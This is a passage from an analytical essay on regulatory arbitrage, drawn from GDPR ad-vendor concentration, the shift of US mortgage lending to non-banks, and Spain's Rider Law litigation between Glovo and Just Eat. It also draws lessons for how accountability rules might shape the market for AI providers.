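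The businesses running the sites, rather than their visitors, chose the vendors. Concentration rose by 25 points both on sites with a known consent tool and on sites without one, and few sites listed their vendors anywhere a visitor was likely to look. So consent doesn't seem to have helped large firms in the other way economists had expected, by leading people to say yes more readily to companies they knew.

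Google may also have had the better product, in which case any pressure to cut vendors would have favoured it. Johnson and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no data on prices or quality. Google was less convenient to use, though, because in 2018 neither it nor Facebook had joined the industry's common system for passing on visitors' consent. Sites had to send them separate signals, and most kept them anyway.

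Some vendors may have lost business because they disclosed that they collected personal data. Peukert and colleagues read vendors' privacy policies from September 2017 and found that vendors whose policies disclosed this received about 6% fewer requests after the GDPR. They interpret this as the law working as intended. But vendors that collected data without saying so would have been in the comparison group, so the drop could partly reflect disclosure rather than collection.

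### Did newcomers lose more?

A law can also protect large firms by keeping new ones out. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million Android apps from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%. Apps launched after the law had more users on average, which is consistent with developers launching only the more promising ones.

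Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was clearing outdated apps from its store at the time. It had announced the clear-out, the first on that scale in the store's ten years, in December 2017. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day at the end of March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters. The Oxford group thinks the original study mostly measured the effect of Google's clear-out.

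That objection is strong against the figure for exits but weaker against the figure for new apps. Janßen and colleagues show that launches also halved on Apple's store, from roughly 200,000 a quarter to 100,000, which Google's clear-out can't have caused. The fall began before May 2018, perhaps because developers saw the law coming or because the app boom was ending. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had held back a finished one. The survey covered developers who stayed in business, so it may understate the damage, but it suggests that the law caused the loss of far fewer than a third of apps.

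Start-ups outside the app stores also found it harder to raise money. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarises a study by Jia, Jin and Wagman, who compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the law took effect, monthly deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to the United States. The fall was 31% for ventures that depended heavily on data and 30% for those under three years old. Comparing the EU with a market outside the law gives stronger evidence than a before-and-after count, but the estimates would also include the effect of any other shock to European technology in 2018.

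Later work weakened part of the finding. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, extended the data to the end of 2019 and separated American from European investors. EU deals led by American investors fell by 21%, while those led by European investors fell by 13%, which was not statistically significant. American investors also joined more deals led by a European partner. They seem to have wanted a nearby partner who understood the rules, which would make this a cost of uncertainty as much as of compliance. Start-ups often waited to see how the big platforms would comply, and many platforms announced their plans only around the deadline.

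Small websites lost readers as well. According to *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021), less popular sites did worse than popular ones, and the resulting concentration of traffic was strongest three to nine months after the law but still present after 18 months. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) also finds that small sites were vulnerable, but that the effect doesn't change steadily with size.

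### A small cost for most firms

The best estimate of the ordinary cost comes from cloud computing. Demirer and colleagues used records from one large cloud provider for 2015 to 2021 and compared EU firms with similar American firms in the same industries. Two years after the law, the EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the comparison predicted. The firms behaved as if the law had made data 22% more expensive, with smaller increases for larger firms.

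Data is a small part of most firms' spending. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised total production costs by about 0.6% for software firms, 0.2% for services and 0.1% for manufacturers. A software company that ignored the law could have undercut a compliant rival by about half a per cent, which few customers would notice. These estimates cover running costs, so they leave out much of what hurts a small firm, such as the first round of legal advice. The study also excludes multinationals, so it can't show how much the law raised Google's costs.

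*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a similar result from Frey and Presidente, who found that the GDPR cut technology firms' profits by 2.1% on average without reducing their sales, and that the burden was heavier for smaller firms. None of these studies estimates the value of the privacy people gained.

### The winners broke the law too

Regulators concluded that Google was breaking privacy law, which counts against the idea that business moved to Google because it was safe. Jia and colleagues point to a GDPR fine on Google that made the news in January 2019, eight months after the law began to apply. Fines over cookies, which are what the website studies measure, came later. The French regulator, CNIL, fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million in December 2020, and the website of the newspaper *Le Figaro* €50,000 in July 2021. In January 2022 it fined Google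 another €150 million and Facebook €60 million. Johnson and colleagues count the December 2020 fines as the first GDPR penalties for cookies, although CNIL brought them under France's own cookie law, which borrows the GDPR's definition of consent.

The enforcement lag for cookies was therefore about 31 months, from May 2018 to December 2020, or nearer 44 months counting to Google's second fine, since the first evidently hadn't brought all its cookie practices into line. The €100 million was less than 0.1% of the company's annual revenue, against a legal maximum of 4%.

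Breaking the law did not obviously win Google any customers, because almost all of its rivals were careless too, which left websites with few careful vendors to switch from. During 2018, most sites that asked for consent made refusing harder than accepting, and many loaded trackers before the visitor had answered. Dutch and Irish regulators called that illegal, but it was still common in 2019.

The websites that did obey were worse off. Advertising sells for about half as much when the advertiser can't recognise the visitor, according to research that Johnson and colleagues cite. If 30% of a careful site's visitors refuse tracking, the site earns 15% less from advertising than a rival that tracks everyone. Over 31 months, it loses about four and a half months of advertising income. A newspaper with thin margins could fail in that time. Nobody seems to have measured whether careful publishers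 failed, and a GDPR study that measured this would be especially useful for judging the harm of waiting for regulators.

### What happened when no fines came

A site's choice of vendors depends on how likely it thinks a fine is. Suppose a site earns €2,000 a year from one extra advertising vendor and expects a €50,000 fine, like *Le Figaro*'s, if a regulator acts. It should drop the vendor if it believes the vendor raises the yearly chance of a fine by more than four percentage points. A nervous manager might well have believed that in May 2018, but it would have been hard to believe by December, when no regulator anywhere had issued a fine for cookies.

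Johnson and colleagues suggest that weak enforcement may have helped bring the vendors back. They had little direct evidence, but the other explanations they could test account for only a small part of the rebound. New consent tools explain about 1% of it and normal industry growth perhaps a fifth. A survey of regulators also fits their suggestion, as 21 of the 30 national authorities said they lacked staff, money or technology.

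Most of the recovery came from sites connecting to vendors they hadn't used before. Only a third of the links that sites broke in the first week had returned by the end of the year, so a vendor that lost its customers in May could have missed the recovery entirely.

Tougher enforcement seems to have helped the large firms again. Johnson and colleagues examined two later increases in pressure, a stricter version of the industry's consent system in autumn 2020 and CNIL's deadline for cookie compliance in spring 2021. Both times, websites cut vendors and market concentration rose. So fines can remove what a firm gains from carelessness, but they also make customers more wary of small suppliers, including careful ones.

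Trackers in apps changed much less. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large effect on the distribution of trackers among apps in Google's UK app store. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* found the structure of the tracking industry largely unaffected, though perhaps more concentrated. The early studies were right about the direction of the change, but the effect was smaller and, outside advertising, shorter-lived than their headline numbers suggest.

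### What carries over to AI providers

The customer's liability is the part of the GDPR case that applies best to AI. A bank that lends on the advice of an AI system has to answer to its own regulator, so it has the same reason as the publisher to prefer a supplier its lawyers already know. That favours OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over a start-up, even if the start-up is more careful.

Fines based on worldwide revenue should have a similar effect. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because both groups faced the same maximum penalty, but the first had less to gain from Europe. The AI Act also ties its fines to worldwide turnover, so for a large model developer with 5% of its sales in Europe, the 3% maximum would equal 60% of a year's European revenue. Such a company might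 well comply strictly or leave Europe, and if it left, its customers there would go to the providers that stayed.

Other parts of the GDPR story apply poorly to AI. A business that has built its work around one or two AI models can't drop a supplier as easily as a website with 14 vendors can. A company that distrusts every AI provider can also run an open-weight model itself, an option websites didn't have with Google's advertising network. The growth of open-weight models in 2026 suggests that big names attract customers less in AI than they did in web advertising.

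The GDPR also pushes firms to hold less data, which conflicts with logging rules that push them to hold more. Prompts often contain personal data, so an AI provider that stores them to catch misuse takes on GDPR duties for every copy. Anthropic's log rule conflicts similarly with its customers' duties of confidentiality.

The greatest difference is that a regulator can see less of what an AI developer does than of what a website does. CNIL audits websites much as Johnson and colleagues did, by loading a page and recording which vendors it contacts, yet it took 31 months to issue a fine over cookies. The EU's AI Office can't find out what a developer trained its model on, or whether it kept its logs, by visiting a website.

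## Shadow banking: how mortgage lending left the banks

The GDPR covered every firm that handled Europeans' data, and the largest vendors gained share. After the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, American regulators put far more pressure on banks than on other mortgage lenders, and the other lenders' share of new home loans rose from about 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015. Economists have estimated how much of that shift came from regulation and how much from technology, but nobody has made a similar estimate for AI.

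A shadow bank, or non-bank lender, is a legal business that lends money but takes no deposits. Most bank supervision exists to protect deposits and the wider banking system, so non-banks avoid most of it, including the rules on how much of their owners' money must back their loans. When loans move to non-banks because the rules are lighter there, this is called regulatory arbitrage.

### How a lender works without deposits

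A bank can fund a mortgage with its depositors' money and keep the loan until the borrower repays it. A non-bank needs its money back quickly, so it works in a short cycle:

1. It approves a borrower under the standards of whoever will buy or insure the loan.
2. It draws on a short-term credit line, usually from a bank, pays out the loan and pledges the new mortgage as security.
3. It sells the mortgage within weeks. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress set up to support home lending, buy standard loans, pool them and guarantee the pools to investors. Ginnie Mae, a government agency, guarantees pools of loans that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures.
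4. It repays the credit line and starts again. Often it keeps the servicing right, a paid job of collecting the borrower's monthly payments.

Lenders kept the loans they sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on their own books for about 40 days on average before selling them. At that pace, a $10 million credit line can finance about $90 million of mortgages a year.

The cycle stops when nobody will buy the loans. Before the crisis, non-banks sold many risky loans to private investors, who stopped buying in 2007. Countrywide, then the largest non-bank, and New Century could no longer fund themselves. Many such lenders went bankrupt or sold themselves to banks. The non-banks that grew afterwards relied on government-backed buyers instead. By 2015, nearly 80% of the loans online lenders made had some kind of government guarantee.

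### Separating regulation from technology

Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, used records that nearly all mortgage lenders in the US must file by law, which name the lender and give details of each application. They sorted the lenders by hand into banks, ordinary non-banks and "fintech" non-banks, which handle almost the whole application online. Between 2007 and 2015, non-banks' share of FHA loans, which mostly go to people with weaker credit, rose from about 45% to 75%, and fintech lenders' share of the whole mortgage market rose from about 3% to 12%.

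Regulation hit some places harder than others, so they could test whether it mattered by comparing counties. If it did, counties where the main banks had to rebuild their capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) should have lost more bank lending than counties where the banks were already strong. They measured four such regulatory pressures and compared how much non-banks' share rose in each county from 2008 to 2015.

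| Pressure on banks | Measure of a county's exposure | Extra rise in non-banks' share, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Higher capital requirements | Growth in local banks' capital ratios, 2008–2015 | 3.4 |
| Harsher capital treatment of servicing rights | Servicing rights relative to local banks' capital in 2008 | 1.9 |
| Lawsuits over mortgages | Settlements that local banks paid, 2008–2015 | 2.0 |
| Closure of a lax regulator in 2011 | Share of 2008 loans from lenders it supervised | 1.2 |

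The last column gives the effect of one standard deviation more exposure, compared with an average rise of about 20 points. The timing also fits. Non-banks' share jumped in 2011 in the counties most exposed to the closure, and it jumped in the counties most exposed to the servicing rule in 2013, when regulators made that rule final.

The lax regulator was the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had too few staff to oversee its lenders. It advertised its leniency to attract more of them, because each one brought in money. Countrywide, which also owned a bank, switched to it from a stricter federal supervisor. The office competed for lenders much as New York's garages competed for drivers by passing their cars.

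County comparisons can't show how much of the national shift came from regulation, since every county felt some of the pressure. For that, Buchak and colleagues built a model in which borrowers choose a lender by its interest rate and its convenience. Banks have one extra feature, γ, the chance that a bank can actually lend to a borrower who would choose it. A bank short of capital or afraid of lawsuits has a lower γ. The model then gives

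bank share ÷ non-bank share = γ × (number of banks ÷ number of non-banks) × exp(−α(r_b − r_n) − q),

where r_b and r_n are the interest rates of banks and ordinary non-banks, α is how strongly borrowers react to rates, and q is how much more convenient borrowers find a non-bank (a negative q means less convenient). Everything except γ comes from the data or stays fixed at its 2008 level, so γ is whatever is needed to explain the shares.

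Across the whole market, banks had about 2.6 times the share of ordinary non-banks in 2007 and 1.3 times in 2015. If rates, convenience and the number of lenders had stayed the same, γ would have fallen from 1 to roughly 0.5, as if banks had turned away half of the borrowers who wanted them.

In the full calculation, Buchak and colleagues attribute about 60% of non-banks' growth from 2008 to 2015 to regulation and about 30% to online technology. That is roughly 12 points for regulation and 6 for technology, out of a rise of just over 20 points.

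### How far to trust the 60%

The method counts anything that made banks lend less at unchanged rates as regulation, including a damaged reputation or a more cautious board. The county results make it likely that regulation was a large part of this, but they don't establish its exact share. Non-banks already made about 30% of the mortgages from the 20 largest lenders in 2004–2006, before many of them failed in the crisis, so some of their later growth was a recovery.

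The 60% also includes the effect of capital rules, which make a bank safer but don't help an outsider find out what it did. Only the lawsuits and the change of supervisor involved someone checking a lender's conduct, and they affected market share less than capital rules did. Accountability overhead alone therefore probably explains well under 60% of the shift.

Banks passed almost none of their extra cost on to borrowers. Ordinary non-banks charged about 0.03 percentage points less than banks for similar loans in the same area, or $60 a year on a $200,000 mortgage. Fintech lenders charged 0.13 points more than banks and still grew, apparently because borrowers were willing to pay for convenience. Banks lost business mostly because they declined to lend. In AI, the closest equivalent is a provider refusing a request or withholding a feature, which would not show up in a comparison of token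 prices.

### The same shift in company loans

Regulation also moved other kinds of lending out of banks. In syndicated loans, which a group of lenders makes jointly to one company, non-banks' share of the funding rose from about 20% in 1992 to 70% in 2014, according to *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (Seru, 2019).

*The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) studies these loans using a register that bank supervisors keep. It compares several banks' stakes in the same loan at the same time, so differences between borrowers cannot explain the results. It also uses features of the American version of Basel III, the international capital standard, that banks had not expected. Banks with less capital cut their stakes more, especially in loans that required a lot of capital, and non-banks bought in. But non-bank funding began growing in the early 1990s,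 long before Basel III, so the new rules can explain only part of that growth.

*The Rise of Shadow Banking* also reports that in the 2008 crisis, companies whose loans depended on non-banks with fragile funding were less likely to get those loans renewed. These companies had benefited from lenders with lighter rules until the lenders' own funding ran short.

Personal loans are a smaller example. A change in accounting rules made banks bring more than $600 billion of assets back onto their books in 2011 and hold capital against them. Seru cites a study by Tang, which found that applications to LendingClub, an online lending platform, rose by about a quarter in the counties with the most affected banks.

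### When the government sued the careful side

Enforcement also moved market share. The FHA insures mortgages with down payments as low as 3.5% and repays the lender if the borrower defaults. Approved lenders decide which loans qualify and must certify that each one follows the rules. The Justice Department argued that filing a claim on a loan that broke those rules was fraud under the False Claims Act, which lets the government collect three times its loss, plus $5,000 to $10,000 per claim.

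In 2011 the government sued Deutsche Bank after examining 21 loans, and the bank settled for $202 million in May 2012. *Government Litigation Risk and the Decline in Low-Income Mortgage Lending* (Frame, Gerardi and colleagues, 2025) lists 31 lenders that settled such cases between 2008 and 2019, for a total of about $5 billion. JPMorgan Chase paid $614 million in February 2014, Bank of America paid $800 million that August, and Wells Fargo paid $1.2 billion in April 2016. The 17 banks and bank affiliates on the list paid about 86% of the total, and the 14 non-banks paid the rest.

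A bank might leave FHA lending because the penalties for wrongly certifying loans can exceed its profits. Suppose it earns $2,000 on an FHA loan, and the FHA loses $60,000 if the borrower defaults. If the government finds that the bank wrongly certified the loan, the bank owes up to $190,000, the profit on 95 loans. FHA lending becomes unprofitable once the bank expects to owe that much on slightly more than 1% of its loans. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, wrote that its settlement had "wiped out a decade of FHA profitability". Banks also couldn't tell which mistakes would make them liable. Jim Parrott, a former White House adviser, told American Banker, in *JPMorgan leads big banks out the door of FHA*, that lenders feared any mistake could.

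A small non-bank faced the same law as a large bank but had less to lose. If its owners have $5 million in the company, a $50 million claim can't cost them more than that $5 million, while a large bank can lose profits from all its other businesses.

| Share of FHA home-purchase loans | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Large banks that the government targeted | over 30% | under 5% |
| Other large banks | about 7% | about 2% |
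| Smaller banks | about 17% | about 17% |
| Large non-banks that the government targeted | about 10% | about 10% |
| Other large non-banks | about 16% | about 16% |
| Smaller non-banks | about 23% | just under 50% |

The non-banks that were sued kept their share, while large banks that had not been sued cut back. Size and a diversified business seem to have mattered more than being sued. Large banks were also slowly losing share of conventional loans, but that decline didn't speed up in 2012, when the first large settlements arrived, so they weren't simply giving up on mortgages.

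### The firms easiest to sue

The government's choice of targets had little to do with how badly their loans performed. Nearly all of the targeted lenders were among the largest 5% of FHA lenders. The targeted lenders' loans from 2004 to 2010 were slightly less likely to go bad within two years than similar loans from other lenders. Early default is an imperfect sign of fraud, because a borrower with forged papers may still pay. Frame and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may also have weighed the fixed cost of an investigation against the money they could recover, which would give them a reason to target big firms.

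The crisis had also removed many of the worst offenders. Bank of America's $800 million settlement involved Countrywide, which it had taken over. In a broader set of mortgage lawsuits that Buchak and colleagues collected, 98% targeted banks, partly because many of the non-banks from the boom years no longer existed. Firms that had grown quickly through careless lending paid nothing if they collapsed, but a bank that bought one paid on its behalf.

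Surviving non-banks mostly settled later than the banks. Apart from two settlements of about $4 million each, their first came in December 2015, almost four years after Citibank and Flagstar settled. Quicken Loans, the best-known fintech lender, settled for $32.5 million in June 2019, about a nineteenth of what JPMorgan paid. By then Quicken had been the country's largest home lender for about two years. The cases differ in size and seriousness, so the sums alone don't prove unfair treatment, but the delay gave non-banks several years to pick up customers the banks had let go.

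### Did non-banks serve people the banks had dropped?

The usual defence of non-banks is that they lent to people whom banks no longer wanted. The FHA episode supports this in part. Frame and colleagues compared counties by the share of their FHA lending that came from large banks in 2010. After 2012, large banks' lending fell by $10.7 million a year more in a county where they had made all the FHA loans than in one where they had made none. Other lenders added $6.1 million, filling nearly 60% of the gap.

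The remaining 40% was a real loss. Total FHA lending fell by about 20% in a county that had relied entirely on large banks, relative to a county that had none. This implies a drop of about 8% in the average county, where large banks had 39% of the market. In the same comparison between counties, the share of home-purchase loans going to low-income households fell by 1.2 percentage points. Rural areas suffered most.

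Credit standards and default rates on new FHA loans did not improve in the exposed counties. In places with few lenders, interest rates rose by 0.06 points. Borrowers were also slightly more likely to deal with a loan officer who had a record of misconduct, although such records are rare everywhere. This suggests that the lawsuits moved business towards somewhat less careful firms without making lending safer.

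The non-banks did not lend recklessly, though. About 5.2% of their FHA loans from 2009 to 2017 went badly overdue within two years, compared with 4.1% for large banks, but their borrowers had slightly lower credit scores. For standard loans, Buchak and colleagues found that the overdue rates of comparable borrowers differed by only about 0.02 percentage points.

The defence is less convincing for the growth of non-banks in general. Li, Lu and Zheng (2024) studied regulatory changes that made lending cheaper for non-banks. In the counties where non-banks expanded, they took share from banks while total mortgage lending stayed the same, so they mostly lent to borrowers whom banks would have served. Small companies in those counties did gain, because banks with other lines of business lent them more, at lower rates.

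### Can the lending return?

In 2019 the Justice Department and the housing department, which runs the FHA, agreed to use the False Claims Act less. According to Phillips & Cohen's *HUD Justice Department agree to avoid False Claims Act for loan violations*, the housing department would handle most violations through its own review board and refer only serious cases, such as systemic or widespread ones. The agreement came seven years after the first large settlements and removed much of the banks' stated reason for leaving.

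Most of the business did not return to the banks. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main American financial regulators, reported in May 2024 that non-banks had made about two-thirds of mortgages in 2022 and held the servicing rights to 54% of mortgage balances. The council warned that banks can cut the credit lines that non-banks depend on during a crisis, just when servicers have to cover missed payments to investors with their own money. It urged Congress to consider an industry-funded scheme to keep failing servicers running.

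In February 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said regulators would propose easier capital treatment of mortgages and servicing rights to draw banks back. This may achieve less than the 60% estimate implies. In later work, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues estimated that changes in the market for resold loans, such as large purchases by the central bank, affect lending much more than changes in capital requirements do. Non-banks have also spent a decade building brands and software, which they will keep if the rules change.

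States still do most of the supervision of non-banks. The law firm Goodwin counted 12 public enforcement actions over mortgage lending and servicing in 2025 (*Mortgage origination and servicing*). States brought nine of them, and Goodwin expects their share to grow.

### What has no match in AI

This shift depended on the government guarantee. An investor who buys a guaranteed pool of mortgages hardly needs to care whether the original lender was careful, so hundreds of little-known firms could sell the same product as JPMorgan. A company that buys AI has no such guarantee and, like the websites under the GDPR, may be held responsible for its supplier's carelessness. Careless AI providers should therefore find it harder to win cautious customers than non-banks did, except where the harm falls on people other than the customer.

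Mortgages are also standard products, so a borrower loses little by switching lenders. But AI models differ in ability, so a buyer may stay with a more accountable provider that has a better model.

Non-banks remained more visible to outsiders than many AI providers are. They filed the same loan-by-loan reports as banks, and the FHA held records on each loan it insured, whoever made it. These records let researchers track lending as it moved from banks to non-banks. When a company moves its work from Claude to an open-weight model on its own servers, no public register records the move.

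The pattern of lawsuits applies better to AI. The government could build its first large case on a sample of 21 loans because the loans had files. A court or regulator investigating an AI provider would also need records to sample, and a provider with zero data retention would have almost none. If the first penalties go to the companies with the most money and the fullest records, other providers will have a reason to keep fewer records.

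## Gig platforms: food delivery riders in Spain

Non-banks won mortgage business partly because lighter rules applied to them, but Spain's food delivery apps all faced the same rule. A 2021 law treats their couriers, known as riders, as employees unless the platform can prove otherwise. Just Eat employed riders, Deliveroo left the country, Uber Eats changed course twice, and Glovo went on using self-employed riders for more than three years. By June 2025 Glovo had 53.8% of the market and Just Eat 14.5%. A Barcelona court rejected the apparent explanation that Glovo beat Just Eat by being less careful.

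Most of what Just Eat paid was wages for riders' work, not the cost of accountability. But employment also creates records. Spanish employers must log working hours, and the 2021 law gave works councils the right to know how algorithms affect working conditions. Two law students, Orive Cruz and Marin Lozano (2026), point out in *La gigantes digitales y trabajo en los márgenes* that a self-employed rider's waiting time often goes unrecorded. A platform that avoids employing its riders therefore saves money and is harder to audit.

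### What an employed rider costs

An employer pays for each hour, while a platform with self-employed riders pays for each delivery. If w is the hourly wage, s the employer's social security contributions as a share of the wage, and n the number of deliveries per hour, an employed rider costs

w(1 + s) ÷ n

per delivery. Spain's minimum wage in 2024, the last year before Glovo changed its model, was €15,876 a year for a full-time job, or about €8.70 for each hour worked. Contributions add roughly a third, which brings the hour to €11.60. Suppose a self-employed rider gets €4 a delivery.

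| Deliveries per hour | Employed rider, cost per delivery | Self-employed rider, cost per delivery | Extra cost of employing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | €7.73 | €4.00 | €3.73 |
| 2 | €5.80 | €4.00 | €1.80 |
| 3 | €3.87 | €4.00 | −€0.13 |

The €4 fee is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out vehicles, insurance and managers. It still shows that the saving comes from not paying riders for the wait between orders. Employing riders costs nothing extra once they make about three deliveries an hour. At two an hour, it adds €1.80, or 9% of a €20 order, which a customer would notice.

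An employer can narrow the gap by scheduling fewer riders. Orive Cruz and Marin Lozano explain that a platform with self-employed riders has the opposite incentive, because it can enlarge its pool of riders without paying them to wait.

Obeying the law was also much cheaper for Just Eat, the firm that obeyed it, than for Glovo. About 80% of Just Eat's business in Spain is a marketplace, in which restaurants deliver their own food, and Just Eat arranges delivery for the other 20%. At Glovo the proportions are reversed. An extra €1.80 per delivery, spread over all orders, would cost Just Eat 36 cents an order and Glovo €1.44.

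Glovo's owner, the German company Delivery Hero, told investors in December 2024 that employing the Spanish riders would reduce its operating profit by about €100 million in 2025. At €1.80 per delivery, €100 million equals roughly 56 million deliveries.

### Four responses to one law

Lower courts disagreed for years about whether Glovo's riders were independent contractors or employees. On 25 September 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that they were employees. In May 2021 the government issued a decree, the Rider Law, which took effect on 12 August. It presumes that a delivery platform's riders are employees but lets the platform prove otherwise.

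Two weeks before the law took effect, Deliveroo announced its plan to leave Spain, and it closed there that November. Spain accounted for less than 2% of the value of its orders, and Deliveroo said that winning a leading position there would take too much investment. The law may only have hastened the exit of a firm that was already losing.

Uber Eats handed deliveries to subcontractors that employed the riders. A year later, in August 2022, it opened its app to self-employed riders again. Glovo had kept using self-employed riders throughout, so Uber Eats had been paying for waiting time that its largest rival didn't pay for. This is the best sign in the Spanish market that one firm's refusal to comply can lead another to do the same, though Uber may also have wanted the flexibility for its own reasons.

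Glovo kept its self-employed riders but rewrote their contracts. Pardo Gabaldón, a labour lawyer, describes the versions of the contract in *El modelo de contratación de los riders de plataformas digitales* (2025).

| Period | Glovo's model | What courts made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to December 2018 | Slot 1 | The Supreme Court ruled against it in 2020 |
| January 2019 to August 2021 | Slot 2, in which riders booked time slots | Administrative courts sided with Glovo in 18 cases |
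| August 2021 to the end of 2024 | Flex, in which riders could refuse orders, send a substitute and work for rivals | A commercial court found it lawful in July 2025 |
| From January 2025 | Employment | – |

Glovo had stopped using Slot 1 almost two years before the Supreme Court ruled on it. According to Orive Cruz and Marin Lozano, Glovo also changed its algorithm so that it no longer penalised riders for refusing orders, because courts had treated that penalty as a sign of employment.

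If the new contracts really made riders independent, Glovo had complied by reorganising its business, which is regulatory arbitrage. If they changed only the wording, Glovo was breaking the law. Spanish courts ruled both ways. In 2025 a judge ruled that more than 3,500 Glovo couriers had been employees, because Glovo set prices and pay, managed their schedules and bore the economic risk (Catalan News' *Judge rules over 3,500 Glovo couriers were misclassified as self-employed*).

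### Large fines and a slow effect

In January 2023 the labour ministry fined Glovo €56.7 million for treating employees as self-employed and for using foreign riders without work permits. That brought its total fines to more than €200 million, according to VIA Empresa's *Glovo, tres anys de turbulències* (2026).

If employing riders costs €100 million a year, Glovo would have saved about €140 million between the Rider Law and that fine. The penalties were therefore nominally large enough to cancel that saving, although they also punished conduct from before the law. But a fine gives a company little reason to change if it expects to overturn it, and Glovo contested the penalties. Pardo Gabaldón reports that all 20 administrative court rulings on its appeals against social security assessments and sanctions were in its favor.

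Glovo announced on 2 December 2024 that it would employ its riders in Spain, almost 40 months after the Rider Law took effect and more than 50 months after the Supreme Court ruling. The enforcement lag was over nine years from when the conduct began in 2015, compared with 31 months for Google's cookies.

The threat of prison probably had more effect than the fines. In December 2022 Spain made it a crime to impose unlawful working conditions by hiring people outside an employment contract, punishable by up to six years in prison. Glovo's founder and chief executive, Óscar Pierre, was due to testify as a suspect the day after the company announced it would hire its riders. Glovo denied that this was an admission and attributed the decision to the new offence and constant pressure from inspectors. *Cronología de cinco años de la 'Ley Rider'* (Olías, 2026) also links the decline in abuses to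 years of sanctions and threats of prison for executives.

The criminal case continued after Glovo changed its model. In September 2026, prosecutors asked for Pierre to stand trial. Later that month, a Barcelona judge closed the investigation, the last step before a decision on whether to hold a trial. The judge wrote that Glovo's arrangement had let it cut costs and had deprived riders of their rights (Chacón, 2026, *Glovo, más cerca de sentarse en el banquillo por la Ley Rider*). Pierre could still appeal.

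### Just Eat sues Glovo

Just Eat sued Glovo for unfair competition in November 2024, before the state had finished and just before Glovo announced its change. It asked for €295,061,051. Careful firms seldom sue like this, and the case is a good test of whether a competitor can do a regulator's work.

Spain's unfair competition law forbids firms from exploiting a significant advantage gained by breaking other laws. Just Eat therefore had to prove that Glovo had broken labour law, that this gave Glovo a significant advantage, and that Just Eat lost money as a result. Just Eat estimated that Glovo had saved more than €645 million by using self-employed riders (Crónica Económica). It claimed €295 million for past and future lost profits, about 46% of the alleged saving. It also asked the court to stop the conduct and have the judgment published in two national newspapers.

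If the €645 million covers 2019 to 2024, it comes to about €108 million a year. That is slightly above Delivery Hero's forecast for 2025, and Glovo probably made fewer deliveries in the early years, so the estimate looks high but not absurd. It also depends on how busy Glovo's riders were. Glovo has records of this, but Just Eat doesn't. At three deliveries an hour, the example above gives no saving.

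At the trial in June 2025, Just Eat argued that self-employed riders had reduced the whole industry's margins (Ara's *Just Eat, in the lawsuit against Glovo*). On 10 July the court dismissed the suit, finding that Glovo's contracts since 2019 were lawful. That was enough to decide the case, but the court added that Just Eat had proved neither the damage nor the saving. The judge attributed the difference in market share to business strategy, above all Glovo's aggressive expansion into new places. Glovo's customers said they valued the app's features, while customers of Just Eat and Uber Eats mentioned price and promotions.

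The customers' answers are evidence against the simplest version of Just Eat's theory, in which Glovo used its savings to undercut its competitors. They don't rule out a version in which the savings paid for Glovo's expansion. According to VIA Empresa, Glovo had yet to make an annual profit by January 2022, so it was probably putting any money it saved on riders into growth.

The judge also compared market shares before and after Glovo began employing riders in January 2025. Glovo's lead had not shrunk, which he took as evidence that self-employment hadn't produced it. This deserves some weight, but the comparison covers only about six months, and Glovo told the court in June that only 80% of its riders were employees. Customers and restaurants also tend to stay with the app that has the most customers and restaurants, so a lead built on an unlawful advantage could outlast it, as non-banks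 kept most of their mortgage business after the government eased the pressure on banks.

La Razón's *La Justicia tumba la demanda de Just Eat contra Glovo* (2025) gives the June 2025 market shares as Glovo 53.8%, Uber Eats 28.5% and Just Eat 14.5%. Measuring how much of Glovo's lead came from its riders' employment status would also require comparable shares from before 2021, ideally for each town, since Glovo entered towns at different times.

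Pardo Gabaldón thinks the dismissal was correct, although he doubts that Glovo fully complied with labour law. No labour court had given a final ruling on the later contracts, so he considers it premature for a commercial court to punish Glovo for breaking that law. He criticises the judge for filling the judgment with political opinions, such as that inspectors yearned for a "completely administered world". Orive Cruz and Marin Lozano argue instead that self-employment moves social costs away from the platform and distorts competition with firms that employ people.

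The suit took less than eight months from filing to judgment, much less time than the public cases took. But the outcome depended on a question of labour law that other courts had not settled. A careful AI provider suing a careless one would have the same problem with the AI Act, which has produced almost no case law.

### What became of the platforms

Just Eat survived in Spain, where it was selling flowers and gifts as well as meals in February 2026, according to a press release (Just Eat, 2026). It has employed more than 2,500 riders there. But most of its restaurants deliver their own orders, so its survival is weak evidence of whether a firm that delivered every order with employees could have stayed in business alongside Glovo.

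Glovo kept its lead but is set to change owners. El Plural's *Uber lanza una opa a la matriz de Glovo* (2026) reported in July that Uber had bid for Delivery Hero, which would sell several businesses, including Glovo in Spain, to an American fund. The sale is probably meant to satisfy competition law, since Uber Eats and Glovo together had 82% of the Spanish market in June 2025. According to VIA Empresa, the buyer, SSW Partners, has little interest in keeping Glovo for long. In August Glovo laid off 436 people, which Economía Digital's *La IA pasa factura al sector del delivery* (2026) attributed to AI rather than to the cost of riders.

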